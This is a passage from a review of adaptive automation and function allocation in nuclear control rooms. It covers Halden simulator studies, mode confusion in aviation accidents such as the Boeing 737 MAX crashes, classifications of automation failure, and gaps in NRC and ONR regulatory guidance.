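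A larger study in 2022 and 2023 used a full-scope simulator in HAMMLAB and 20 licensed operators from Sweden and the United States. *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors* (Arigi and Eitrheim, 2024) reports that four crews of two and four crews of three each ran six reactors. The researchers let the crews organise themselves. In crews of two, the operators split the control room down the middle and took three units each. In crews of three, each operator took two units, but often one acted, another checked the action and the third watched all six.

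In one scenario, the reactor's power began to rise abnormally. All four three-person crews noticed within seconds from the large overview display, while all four two-person crews missed it for at least a few minutes. If crew size made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Training is another possible explanation, because the first two crews learned the simulator from pictures in a classroom and the later ones practised on the simulator itself. The first crews tested had two members, so training could explain slow detection in some of the small crews, but hardly in all four.

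Operators' workload ratings didn't show this difference. They gave the ratings aloud, from 1 to 10, after each scenario, and the ratings rose with difficulty but were similar in both kinds of crew. Arigi and Eitrheim suggest that crews kept their workload tolerable by changing how they worked. When scenarios became difficult, crews of two no longer checked all of each other's actions, and they relied more on alarms than on watching the plant.

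An adaptive system triggered by those workload ratings would have treated both kinds of crew alike, even though the smaller crews had given up some of their protection against mistakes. Parasuraman and colleagues raised this possibility in 1992, noting that people manage their own workload. The licensed crews here appear to have done so by monitoring less. A measure of what the crew has stopped doing, such as skipped checks, might give a better warning.

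The crews of three also practised a kind of adaptive allocation among themselves. The job of monitoring all six units often passed to whoever had the least to do. This let the others work without interruption, but monitoring suffered when that person had to help with a check. In some of the more complicated scenarios, crews spoke less and wrongly assumed that they knew who was doing what. Even colleagues in the same room can lose track of a handover, so a computer that takes and returns tasks will need to signal each change clearly.

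The 2009 experiment had produced more favourable results for monitoring by crews with two plants, but the researchers measured situation awareness rather than the time to notice a particular fault. The later study did not try to measure the effect of long, quiet watches. Its scenarios lasted 10 to 20 minutes and became steadily harder, and the operators had to think aloud, which would make it hard for their attention to lapse.

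Halden has since been preparing scenarios and workload measures for a further study on the same simulator, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) concludes that analysts will need to pay more attention to latent errors, which lie hidden until the plant needs the affected equipment. For example, a technician might leave a valve closed after maintenance, causing an automatic cooling system to fail weeks later. Adjusting the operators' workload at the moment of failure would do little to prevent this kind of error.

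### Which pattern the results follow

The more closely these studies resemble a real control room, the less control the researchers had over the automation.

| Study | Participants | Task | How the allocation changed | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jou, Yenn and Yang | Graduate students | Reactor shutdown | On a schedule | Laboratory results |
| Le Blanc and colleagues | 16 laboratory staff | Simplified process plant | By operator command in one condition | Laboratory results for performance |
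| Thornburg and colleagues | 36 people without nuclear experience | Four-hour watch and one alarm | It didn't | Neither |
| Bisio and Bloch | Users of a prototype | One normal procedure | By an adaptive assistant | Neither |
| Arigi and Eitrheim | 20 licensed operators | Six reactors | Between crew members | Halden results, with a warning about monitoring |

Of these studies, the Idaho experiment best supports the laboratory pattern, because it measured the same people's performance during both routine work and faults. Jou, Yenn and Yang used a nuclear task and found reduced situation awareness, which the Idaho questions were too easy to detect. The small reactor studies look more like Halden's earlier work. Experienced operators faced a demanding new arrangement and mostly coped, although the missed power rise shows that operators can cope with the visible tasks while a decline elsewhere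 goes unnoticed.

Expertise may not explain the difference, because the studies also differed in design. In the studies with novices, researchers deliberately varied the level of automation, and in Idaho they made the automation fail repeatedly. In the small reactor studies, they varied the number of people or reactors instead. A licensed crew might have done no better than the Idaho staff in the same comparison.

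As a next step, Le Blanc and colleagues proposed a series of experiments with licensed operators in Idaho's full-scale control room simulator. The first would compare manual, intermediate and fully automatic operation. It would not include the operator-commanded condition, so the series would have begun without testing adaptive allocation on a professional crew.

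## Mode confusion and automation failure in accidents and in recent Halden work

Accidents also provide evidence of how professionals lose track of what automation is doing. The best-documented cases come from aviation, where flight recorders preserve what the automation did and what the pilots said.

### Acting for the wrong mode

Mode confusion occurs when the automation changes mode and the operator misses the change and acts, or waits, as if the old mode were still active. Suppose a feedwater controller can either hold the water level steady or hold the valve in a fixed position. While the plant needs a constant flow of water, the two modes look the same, because neither the valve nor the level moves. If the controller switches to the fixed-position mode then, only a small label on the screen changes. Twenty minutes later the reactor's power rises, more water boils away and the level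 starts to fall. An operator who missed the change will expect the controller to correct the level, and may wait too long before acting.

The delay also makes the mistake hard to trace. When the plant behaves oddly, the operator has little reason to connect this to a mode change 20 minutes earlier.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods wrote in 1995 that extra modes let people do a task in whichever way suits the situation, but also require them to know how each mode works and keep checking which one is active. Sarter later defined mode awareness to include the automation's future configuration and behaviour. By that definition, a pilot who reads the current mode correctly but doesn't expect the next change is only partly aware. Reviewers also cite Kathleen Mosier's 2013 work for the finding that people often fail to notice mode changes.

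Skraaning and Jamieson attribute two airliner crashes partly to unexpected or hidden automation modes. When Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco in 2013, the pilots expected the automatic throttle to maintain the aircraft's speed, but the pilot's own earlier actions had put it into a mode that did not adjust the throttle. The aircraft became too slow and hit a sea wall in front of the runway. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter reading caused the automatic throttle to switch to the mode for the last moments of a landing. It cut the engines to idle while the aircraft was still hundreds of metres up.

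### What a collection of accidents can show

In 2019 Valerie Gawron listed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation. Endsley sorted them in her 2024 criticism of Jamieson and Skraaning.

| Problem or contributing factor | Share of cases |
|---|---:|
| Pilots out of the loop or with poor situation awareness | 58% |
| Pilots had difficulty directing the automation | 36% |
| Pilots confused about what the automation was doing | 27% |
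| Complex logic that behaved unexpectedly or unsuitably | 61% |
| Mode errors | 38% |
| Wrong inputs to the automation | 8% |

One case could have several problems, so the shares add up to more than 100%. At least one figure must be slightly off, since no whole number of cases out of 26 gives 36%.

Endsley's 38% covers cases in which someone accidentally selected the wrong mode or disengaged the system, so it is not the share of cases with mode confusion as defined here. If a crew missed a change that the automation made by itself, the case might instead count as confusion about what the automation was doing.

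These figures don't show how often automation causes trouble, because Gawron chose cases in which it played a part. The list leaves out flights on which a crew misread the mode and landed safely, as well as accidents that automation prevented. Suppose ten crashes in 10 million flights involved a misread mode. The list would be the same whether crews misread the mode on one flight in 1,000 or one in ten, but one misreading in 1,000 would have ended in a crash in the first case and one in 100,000 in the second.

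Endsley used the cases mainly to argue that experienced people in complex settings do fall out of the loop. The cases support that, and they are good evidence that the problem is not limited to students in laboratories. But they do not test the routine-failure trade-off, which would require comparing accident rates for more and less automated aircraft flying under similar conditions.

### The nuclear evidence on modes

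Little direct evidence exists on mode confusion in nuclear control rooms. The simulator studies described earlier mostly measured performance, workload or general situation awareness, and operators were not asked which mode was active. The closest results come from the small reactor trials. Two operators, each responsible for three reactors, never confused one unit with another, but members of some larger crews lost track of which colleague was doing what.

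Interest in the subject is growing as designers plan control rooms for several reactors. Stephanie Pavao and colleagues presented a paper on mode confusion in such control rooms at the American Nuclear Society's 2025 conference on instrumentation and human-machine interfaces. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026), an article for the same society, names mode confusion as a new source of error in digital control rooms. The concern is reasonable, but designers can't tell from it how often licensed operators would misread a mode or how quickly they would recover.

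### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes interested nuclear researchers because the pilots were dealing with automation they could not see. Jamieson, Skraaning and Jeffrey Joe analysed the crashes in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (2022) and called them a catastrophic failure of transparency. They had already described the crashes in detail in their 2020 report on transparency in nuclear plants.

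As Skraaning and colleagues explain there, Boeing wanted larger, more efficient engines on a 1960s airframe. The engines didn't fit under the wings, so the designers mounted them further forward and higher up. This made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply and stall the aircraft. To make the MAX fly like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand, and no display showed them when it was active.

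On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated the MCAS software. The pilots tried to raise the nose, and the software pushed it down again. The crashes killed 346 people.

This mode confusion was unusual because pilots who thought they alone controlled the aircraft's pitch had no reason to suspect otherwise. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and out of the training for pilots moving to the MAX. The designers considered an MCAS failure light but later combined it with the failure light for a related system. The minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training.

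Skraaning and colleagues advise deciding how much to show by testing the design with people in realistic situations. They do not conclude that every automatic function needs a display. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves many lives, and operators could not follow a display of everything a plant's automation does. Skraaning and colleagues even wonder whether MCAS might have been safe without a display if it had compared several sensors.

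A display for MCAS might also have helped less than one would expect. The pilots' confusion began before MCAS activated, because the same faulty sensor had already set off other warnings. According to an NRC review (2022) of the lessons for digital control systems in nuclear plants, investigators had found failures in how MCAS was developed, reviewed and introduced, and in training and oversight.

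### Four kinds of failure

Whether the automation failed in these crashes depends on how failure is defined. In his 2024 talk, Skraaning said both that MCAS worked exactly as its designers intended and that it failed by becoming uncontrollable when it received unreliable data. MCAS didn't fail if failure means only a breakdown of the automation itself. A definition that includes every misunderstanding between people and automation covers MCAS, but it also covers the confusion of a student pilot who has not yet learned how an autopilot works.

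Skraaning and Jamieson proposed an intermediate approach in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, which appeared online in 2023. They sorted the ways work with automation goes wrong into four categories. The feedwater examples below are invented, but they later placed the aviation cases in their scheme themselves.

| Category | What goes wrong | Feedwater example | Aviation case |
|---|---|---|---|
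| Elementary failure | The automation stops or produces bad output | The controller loses power | Midwest Express 490: ice made the airspeed reading unreliable |
| Systemic failure | The automation runs, but its links with the rest of the system cause trouble | The controller compensates for a failing valve and so hides it | Air Transat 236: automation hid a component fault |
| Breakdown of interaction | The design prevents people from understanding or directing the automation | The controller changes mode without a clear signal | Asiana 214 and Turkish 1951: hidden modes |
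| Human or organisational slip | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, often because of poor training, fatigue or bad policies | An operator switches the controller off by accident | Eastern 401: the crew accidentally disengaged an automatic function |

The Air Transat flight shows how automation can hide a fault while working normally. Over the Atlantic in 2001, the aircraft began to leak fuel near its right engine. The fuel system, whose rules did not allow for a leak, automatically moved fuel from a tank in the tail to the wings. This topped up the leaking side and delayed the warning that the wings were out of balance. Both engines eventually ran out of fuel, and the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores.

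The stuck valve in Halden's 2002 procedure experiment stopped the automated procedure, but the Air Transat fuel system kept working during the leak and, for a while, made the fuel readings look more normal than they should have.

### The replies to the classification

The journal published 15 commentaries in 2024, followed by Skraaning and Jamieson's response. Several commentators argued that the categories overlap. Loft asked how a breakdown caused by a hidden mode differs from a systemic failure caused by a hidden flaw in the automation's logic. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, even if they shouldn't, but create logical flaws by accident. That distinction is useful to designers, who can remove an unnecessary mode but have to search for a flaw, though operators face much the same puzzle in both cases.

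Skraaning and Jamieson's treatment of sensors is also hard to follow. They count a faulty sensor that makes automation behave erratically, as with MCAS, as a systemic failure, but they put the iced-up instrument on the Midwest Express flight under elementary failures, so two researchers could easily classify the same accident differently.

Endsley objected that the classification mixes causes with effects. For example, it lists an accidental deactivation as a slip, but a poor interface may have caused it. She preferred a model of the barriers that can stop a failure from becoming an accident, such as good displays and training. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they wanted to help researchers put realistic failures into experiments, not to model cause and effect. They feared that a scheme covering everything that can go wrong would be too broad to test.

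They also conceded Endsley's point that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the categories. This is the most important gap in the classification, because if operators found a hidden component fault no harder to manage than a loss of power, the distinction would matter much less for safety.

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argued that human factors specialists should focus on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed. Skraaning and Jamieson found this too limiting, because they wanted to understand which failures recur before choosing a remedy. Mumaw's approach suits hidden modes, since a computer always has a record of its own mode and can display it. It is harder to apply to a leak or a blocked valve that the automation has not detected.

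*Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), by van Paassen and colleagues, proposed four classes based on how people and automation interact. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, van Paassen and colleagues also pointed out that for operators, any loss of the automation's help amounts to a failure of the automation. Emilie Roth used the 2011 accidents at Fukushima Daiichi as a nuclear example. She argued that interactions within the automation help explain why similar plants ended up differently after the same disaster. Some of these were "race" conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

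Kanaan and Donmez checked the classification against research on automated driving. They classified 93 failure events from 164 studies, and 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes. Only two studies used a systemic failure. The result supports Skraaning and Jamieson's complaint that researchers test a narrow range of failures, but it contradicts their impression that researchers usually choose a sudden, unexplained loss of the automation. It also means that researchers have tested hidden modes in many experiments with drivers but in few, if any, with reactor operators.

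### HAMMSAT

Halden has begun to test systemic failures in a small laboratory called HAMMSAT, short for HAMMLAB satellite. Skraaning and Jamieson cite this work to answer Endsley's point about missing evidence. They plan to find out whether systemic failures cause problems for operators in realistic simulations, and to look for remedies only if the failures do.

In the set-up Skraaning described in 2024, one operator at a time runs a single simulated small modular reactor, using the displays and automatic functions that came with the simulator. The researchers introduce scenarios with systemic failures. In his example, the automation has no information about a fault in the plant and keeps controlling to its own targets, which hides the fault. Automatic systems also work against each other, and the automation does not detect that it has reached its limits.

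In a feedwater system, for instance, one controller might open a valve to raise the water level while another slows the pump to limit the flow. Each would appear to be working normally. The operator would have to work out the problem from the behaviour of the whole plant, and an alarm for a single component might mislead them.

Testing one person at a time is cheaper than testing a crew, which should make larger samples possible. But it also removes the colleague who might notice that the valve is unusually far open, so the results may exaggerate the danger to a full crew. To show that hiding the fault causes the harm, the researchers would need to compare the hidden fault with the same fault when the automation is off or clearly displays what it is compensating for. Skraaning's outline does not mention such a comparison.

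Nuclear operators' training mostly teaches them to follow procedures, but Skraaning and Jamieson also suspect that hidden faults require problem-solving instead. If so, years of experience might help less in HAMMSAT than in the earlier Halden experiments, where crews generally coped well.

At least two HAMMSAT experiments have taken place. Skraaning, Daniel Odéen and Jamieson were due to present the second in May 2025, according to IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025*. The results do not seem to have reached the open literature by October 2026, so it is still unclear whether systemic failures are harder for reactor operators than other failures.

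### When a task changes hands during a hidden fault

Adaptive allocation could make a hidden fault more dangerous, because a task may pass between the operator and the automation before anyone knows about the fault. Suppose a feedwater valve is normally 50% open, and a growing blockage cuts the flow through it by 1% of the normal amount each minute. The controller compensates by opening the valve further.

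| Minutes since the blockage began | Flow at any given opening, compared with normal | Opening needed | Water level |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | Normal |
| 20 | 80% | 63% | Normal |
| 40 | 60% | 83% | Normal |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | Normal |
| 55 | 45% | More than 100% | Falling |

A trigger based on the water level would not respond for 50 minutes, and by then the valve would be fully open. Suppose instead that a workload trigger gives control of the valve to an underused operator after 40 minutes. The level looks normal, but the valve is 83% open. If the operator notices this, there are ten minutes to deal with the blockage before the level starts to fall. But if the operator sets the valve to its usual 50%, the flow will drop to 60% of what the steam generator needs.

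Something similar happened on Aeroflot Nord Flight 821, which crashed near Perm, Russia, in 2008. The two engines needed different throttle settings to produce the same thrust, and the automation compensated for the resulting imbalance. When the automation disengaged, the pilots lost control. After Mumaw raised this case, Skraaning and Jamieson added it to their classification as a form of systemic failure.

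Switching from manual to automatic control could also cause trouble. An operator controlling the blocked valve by hand has to keep opening it, and the extra work might push a workload reading over its threshold. The automation would then take over the valve from the person most likely to notice the fault, and continue compensating for it. The operator's workload would fall, so the system would appear to have helped.

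Each change also gives the crew another possible explanation for odd behaviour. If the water level starts to fall five minutes after a handover, they may reasonably suspect the system is in the wrong configuration and spend time checking while the blockage gets worse. With a static allocation, they could rule this out sooner.

Halden researchers are also studying adaptive systems. In *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024) discuss the safety challenges of computerised procedures that adapt to the situation. They expect such procedures could significantly affect safety through their effect on operators. This work appears to be separate from HAMMSAT, but an adaptive procedure that changes configuration during a hidden fault would be a useful test for both.

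A designer could prevent the system from changing configuration when the plant is in an abnormal state, but this would work only for faults that the automation can detect. For the blocked valve, it might be more useful for each handover message to show how far the automation's output is from its usual value, as in "valve 83% open, normally 50%". The message would have to be short, because the explanatory display backfired in the Army experiment.

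## Adaptive allocation in reactor designs and regulatory reviews

Designers of real reactors have mostly left changes of configuration to the operators. O'Hara and Higgins looked for adaptive automation in commercial nuclear power and described three cases: the control system of a large boiling water reactor, the French prototype FITNESS, and a small modular reactor whose designers they visited in 2016. None measures how busy or tired an operator is.

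### A control system that gives the work back

The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR) is a General Electric design, and the first units started up in Japan in the 1990s. Its Power Generation Control System manages normal operation in one of three modes, which the operators select:

- **Manual:** the operators decide what to do and do it without help from the system.
- **Semi-automatic:** the system monitors the plant and the operators' actions and gives guidance, but it doesn't operate anything.
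- **Automatic:** the system carries out the control actions.

The semi-automatic mode is therefore only advisory. Even in automatic mode, the system cannot change a safety-related system and instead prompts an operator to make the change by hand.

The system also switches to manual by itself when it detects an abnormal condition or a major change in the plant, such as a turbine trip or a scram (an emergency shutdown of the reactor). This is nearly the opposite of what the workload theory recommends. Under that theory, which a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard includes as a guideline, adaptive automation should help most when workload is highest and somewhat less when it is lowest. The ABWR's control system instead switches to manual after a scram, when alarms arrive quickly and the crew has to check several systems and start the emergency procedures.

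O'Hara and Higgins give no reason for this choice. One plausible reason is that a program for normal operation follows sequences that assume a normal plant. If it is raising power when the turbine trips, its next step could be useless or work against the protection system. Stopping is safer because it doesn't require the program to identify what has happened.

Having the control system withdraw after a scram also simplifies the safety analysis, because engineers don't have to show that it would take the right actions in every accident. The crew can follow the emergency procedures without working out what a complicated program is doing, and they can practise for the change because the rule is fixed. With a workload trigger, two crews in the same accident could end up with different configurations because one was calmer.

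The crew mainly loses the program that coordinated the individual controllers. Those controllers, such as the one for feedwater, presumably keep running, and the protection system still acts by itself.

The disadvantage is that operators who may have been supervising for weeks get work back at one of the busiest moments, without having asked for it. If the turbine trips halfway through an automatic start-up, for example, the crew has to find out which steps the program finished and which it left incomplete. A display of the last completed step would help, but the crew would still have to read it while responding to the trip.

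### NuScale's checkpoints and displays

When O'Hara and Higgins visited NuScale, its reactors were to produce 50 megawatts each. The NRC later accepted a minimum crew of six licensed operators for a plant with up to 12 reactors. It certified the 50-megawatt design in 2023 and approved a version with six 77-megawatt reactors in 2025. NuScale had not finished the design in 2016, and it is unclear how many of the features described here were kept.

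With so few operators, NuScale needed a lot of automation. It considered automating a task if it was repetitive or continuous, or if automation would clearly improve performance. To keep operators involved, its designers divided the start-up into several automatic sequences with a checkpoint after each. The operators had to verify that each sequence had run correctly before they started the next.

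The design handled boron similarly. Boron dissolved in the reactor water absorbs neutrons, so its concentration affects the nuclear reaction. The automation would monitor the concentration and recommend adding or diluting boron. An operator could accept, modify or reject the recommendation.

Both are examples of operation by consent. They give operators regular reasons to look at the plant, but the division of work stays the same whether the operators are busy or idle, so this part of the design is closer to a static allocation. Consent also doesn't guarantee a careful check. In the life-support experiment, some students approved repairs based on a wrong diagnosis.

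NuScale also planned for operators to periodically perform normally automated tasks by hand, to preserve their manual skills. This does change the allocation, but on a schedule instead of in response to workload. The practice might also make operators better at noticing failures, as scheduled manual work did in the 1996 monitoring experiment.

NuScale's staff identified possible uses of adaptive automation, all of them in the interface. When a reactor tripped, its alarm system would automatically silence the alarms so that operators could concentrate on the more important ones. During a disturbance, the large overview display would rearrange to show information relevant to the cause. The automation would also select the correct reactor when an operator responded to an alarm, which should prevent some actions on the wrong unit.

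These changes would save the crew from searching for displays when they have little time. But if the computer misidentified the cause, it could fill the largest screen with information that supported the wrong explanation. The crew would need a quick way to return to the standard display and training that explained why they might need to.

The NuScale and ABWR approaches are compatible. After a trip, a plant could return control to the operators, as the ABWR does, while the computer takes over more of the work of finding and arranging information. This would help the crew with their workload without making them supervise a program operating the plant in unusual conditions.

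### Who starts the change

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that the nuclear systems they examined are all operator-commanded and that other triggers are unlikely in the near future. But their own descriptions include exceptions. Plant events, rather than operators, trigger the ABWR's return to manual and NuScale's changes to alarms and displays.

Apart from the protection systems, operators command every increase in the automation of plant control, while events can reduce automation or change the interface. This summary is based on only three designs, of which one was a prototype and another was unfinished at the time.

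The count also depends on what qualifies as adaptive. O'Hara and Higgins exclude an ordinary choice between manual and automatic control, because that choice doesn't usually depend on the operator's workload. They include the ABWR's control system, although their description doesn't connect its modes to workload either.

Experts disagree about whether changes in allocation should normally remain under the operator's command. O'Hara and Higgins compare two sets of design principles. In 2007, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advised that adaptive systems should at first leave authority with the operator, either by asking permission for a change or by announcing one that the operator can veto. They made exceptions for certain safety responses. In 2009, Steinhauser and colleagues preferred to let the system control the changes, with the operator able to intervene.

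O'Hara and Higgins find the 2007 advice reasonable for now. They doubt that designers can yet follow the 2009 advice, because it is hard to record reliable physiological signals from operators moving around a control room. That objection applies to triggers based on the operator's state but not to event triggers, because a plant already detects its own trips reliably.

### What a regulator would need to see

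A regulator reviewing an adaptive allocation needs evidence that crews can work in each configuration, handle each transition and cope when the trigger for a transition fails, whereas a static allocation has only one division of work to assess. A crew might run the plant well by hand and supervise it well in automatic mode but still lose track of what is happening during the change between them.

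The direction of the change also matters, since handing a start-up to the automation is different from taking back a half-finished one. The trigger can fail by not changing the configuration when it should, by changing it unnecessarily, or by switching back and forth. When the operator triggers the change, the equivalent failures include forgetting to request it and selecting the wrong mode.

The number of cases to test grows quickly with the number of configurations. A system with three configurations has six possible transitions. If each transition can fail to happen or happen at the wrong time, there are also 12 trigger failures, which brings the total to 21 cases. Testing each case in five plant scenarios would take 105 simulator runs per crew, or more than two and a half 40-hour weeks at an hour per run. Applicants will therefore test only a sample, and the regulator has to judge whether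 the sample includes the most dangerous transitions.

Even a well-chosen sample can miss rare mistakes. Suppose 5% of crews would misunderstand a certain handover. If eight crews each perform it once, the chance that all eight get it right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The test would need 59 crews to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A successful test is therefore only part of the evidence. The designer also needs to explain why a misunderstood handover would do little harm.

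Operator-commanded systems are also harder to test, because crews choose the mode and may never use some modes during the tests, which would leave little evidence about those modes. Testers could assign the mode in some runs to check whether each configuration works, and let crews choose in other runs to see whether they choose sensibly.

Someone then has to turn many results, some of which may conflict, into a decision. O'Hara and Higgins suggest using a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a design is safe. They describe a 2015 proposal by Skraaning, of the Halden studies, and a colleague, Strand. Under it, the validation team would examine the results for each crew, operator and scenario, and consider the lowest scores as well as the averages. The lowest scores would be especially important for an adaptive system, because good results in 20 cases could hide one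 transition that leaves the crew confused.

### Where the NRC's guidance falls short

The NRC has assessed whether its guidance could support such a review. *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes), a companion to the O'Hara and Higgins report, examines the relevant guidelines in NUREG-0711 and NUREG-0700. NRC reviewers use NUREG-0711 to assess how an applicant designed and tested a control room, and NUREG-0700 to assess its displays and controls.

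| Topic | Sufficient | Sufficient in outline | Insufficient or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an allocation | Giving people a role that suits their strengths | Responsibility for monitoring automation and taking over | Adaptive allocation as an option; roles that change |
| Configurations | – | Whether to define them in advance | What should change; how many to have; how long each should last |
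| Triggers | – | – | Which kind to use; where to set the invoking threshold |
| Displays and controls | Announcing, explaining and confirming changes; detecting failures; operator-commanded changes | – | Overriding system-triggered changes; delegating tasks; building configurations during operation |
| Testing and validation | 8 of 13 guidelines | 3 of 13, on workload, situation awareness and work with the interface | 2 of 13, on effects on human performance and tasks that change with the configuration |

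The sufficient guidelines mostly cover what any automated system needs, while the gaps concern the features that make a system adaptive. A reviewer can check that the screen indicates a change of configuration, but has no standard for judging whether the change should have happened at that moment.

Performance is harder to measure in a validation test when the operators' tasks change during a scenario. Under NUREG-0711, applicants identify the operators' main tasks in each scenario and measure how well the operators perform them. If the automation takes over the feedwater valve halfway through, the operator's task changes from controlling the valve to checking the automation. Higgins and colleagues want guidance on how to identify the main tasks when they depend on the configuration.

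Some of the guidelines they judged sufficient also look doubtful. One requires the interface to warn operators of a system-triggered change early enough for them to override it. That suits a gradual change during start-up, but the ABWR returns to manual control after an event that may come without warning. The guideline also depends on operators having a way to override the change, and Higgins and colleagues found no guidance on designing the controls for this.

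They judged the guidance on detecting failures sufficient because they had identified no failures unique to adaptive systems. But elsewhere they warn that a poorly chosen trigger may not change the configuration when it should, or may change it when it shouldn't, which cannot happen in a static system. General guidance on failed equipment is unlikely to help much here, because the trigger may be working as designed but with the wrong threshold.

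A supplementary note in NUREG-0700 also overstates the benefits of adaptive automation. It says that adaptive automation improves situation awareness and the operator's ability to recover when automation fails, but the evidence that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed is weaker on both points. A reviewer who relied on the note might therefore ask too little of an applicant.

The NRC can still review an adaptive design despite these gaps. Higgins and colleagues suggest that reviewers adapt existing criteria, apply general human factors principles, examine the applicant's tests, and check that the final validation covers the issues that lack guidance. This is sensible, but it relies more on tests that can include only a few crews and transitions. Higgins and colleagues also recommend measuring teamwork, trust in automation and loss of skill. A validation lasting a few days can't show how much skill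 operators will lose over several years, so the plant would have to keep measuring skill after it opened.

### Deciding when an allocation should change

Before a reviewer can assess configurations and triggers, the applicant has to explain why the allocation should change. The NRC's guidance is based on a method from the early 1980s that compares how well people and automation would perform each function. If only one would perform it well, or if one is clearly better, that one gets the function. If neither would perform it well, the designers have to change the function. If both would perform it about equally well, the designers can decide on other grounds.

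Functions that either operators or automation can perform well seem the best candidates for adaptive allocation. Closing the valves around a ruptured steam generator might be one. But the 1980s method assumes that even these functions will have a fixed allocation.

Later methods include adaptive allocation but offer little help in deciding when to use it. Bindewald, Miller and Peterson proposed in 2014 that tasks suited to both people and automation should move between them according to workload. O'Hara and Higgins object that a fixed division could also work for these tasks. For example, designers could automate the detailed steps and give operators a related group of higher-level tasks, which might help them understand the state of the whole plant. The final step of a method from the US Electric Power Research Institute is to choose a static or dynamic allocation, but the conference paper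 describing the method gives no specific guidance on how to choose.

NRC staff returned to the subject in June 2025 in two papers presented at a conference in Chicago and summarised in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*. Morrow, Xing and Hughes Green argued that a strict choice between people and automation cannot describe work that the two share. For instance, a computerised procedure system may collect and evaluate information but still need an operator to oversee it.

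Green, Buchanan and D'Agostino considered reactors that may stay safe without any human action. Some designs can cool the fuel by natural circulation, in which temperature differences keep the water moving without pumps. The two papers relate to a licensing rule for advanced reactors that the NRC proposed in October 2024. It would require applicants to show how they had divided safety functions among active systems, passive systems and the reactor's inherent properties, and between people and automation.

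Passive cooling could make adaptive allocation easier to accept. If the fuel stays cool whatever the crew does, a confused handover between crew and automation may reduce electricity production without threatening safety. But people still build and maintain passive systems, so an unnoticed error, such as a valve left closed, could obstruct natural circulation. The regulator would have to check that the system was independent of the crew before accepting weaker evidence about handovers.

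NRC staff published the review on 31 December 2025. Most of the sources that discussed keeping people involved favoured letting people control the changes. They overwhelmingly preferred a moderate level of automation, in which the computer acts with approval or gives the operator time to intervene. NuScale's checkpoints follow the same approach. The sources disagreed about whether a change should depend on the operator's condition or on the demands of the task.

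The agreement may be less broad than it seems, because the reviewers did not screen the results for any search term that returned more than 1,000 papers. They searched reference lists for papers they had missed, and found 44 of the 123 sources that way. Papers found this way tend to be ones that researchers in the same field already cite. The reviewers also excluded research on driving, which includes many experiments on handovers between people and automation, because they considered driving too different from running a plant.

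The review suggests comparing allocations on simplified simulators such as Rancor, which people without nuclear training can use, so studies could have larger samples and find rare handover mistakes more easily. However, the reviewers recommend these simulators mainly for practised actions and rule-based tasks. Studies of hidden faults that require operators to work out an unfamiliar problem would still need experienced crews and a more complete simulator.

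The review ends with the question of which framework designers should use to trigger, monitor and manage changes in allocation. The NRC therefore still had not settled the questions of configurations and thresholds, the main gaps that Higgins and colleagues had found.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) revised its guide for inspectors, *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023), to match the British version of an international standard, IEC 61839. O'Hara and Higgins had found that the 2000 edition of the standard allows shared functions but does not mention adaptive ones. ONR also extended its principles on automation. A research specification, *Provision of Human Factors Guidance in the Area of Substantiation*, identifies a need to better understand advanced interfaces in new reactors, including those with high levels of automation.

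ONR's general safety principles may matter more for an adaptive design. In its guidance on procedures, ONR prefers passive safety measures and expects a robust justification for relying on administrative ones, such as instructions that people have to follow. A design that was safe only if an operator remembered to request more automation would presumably need similar justification.
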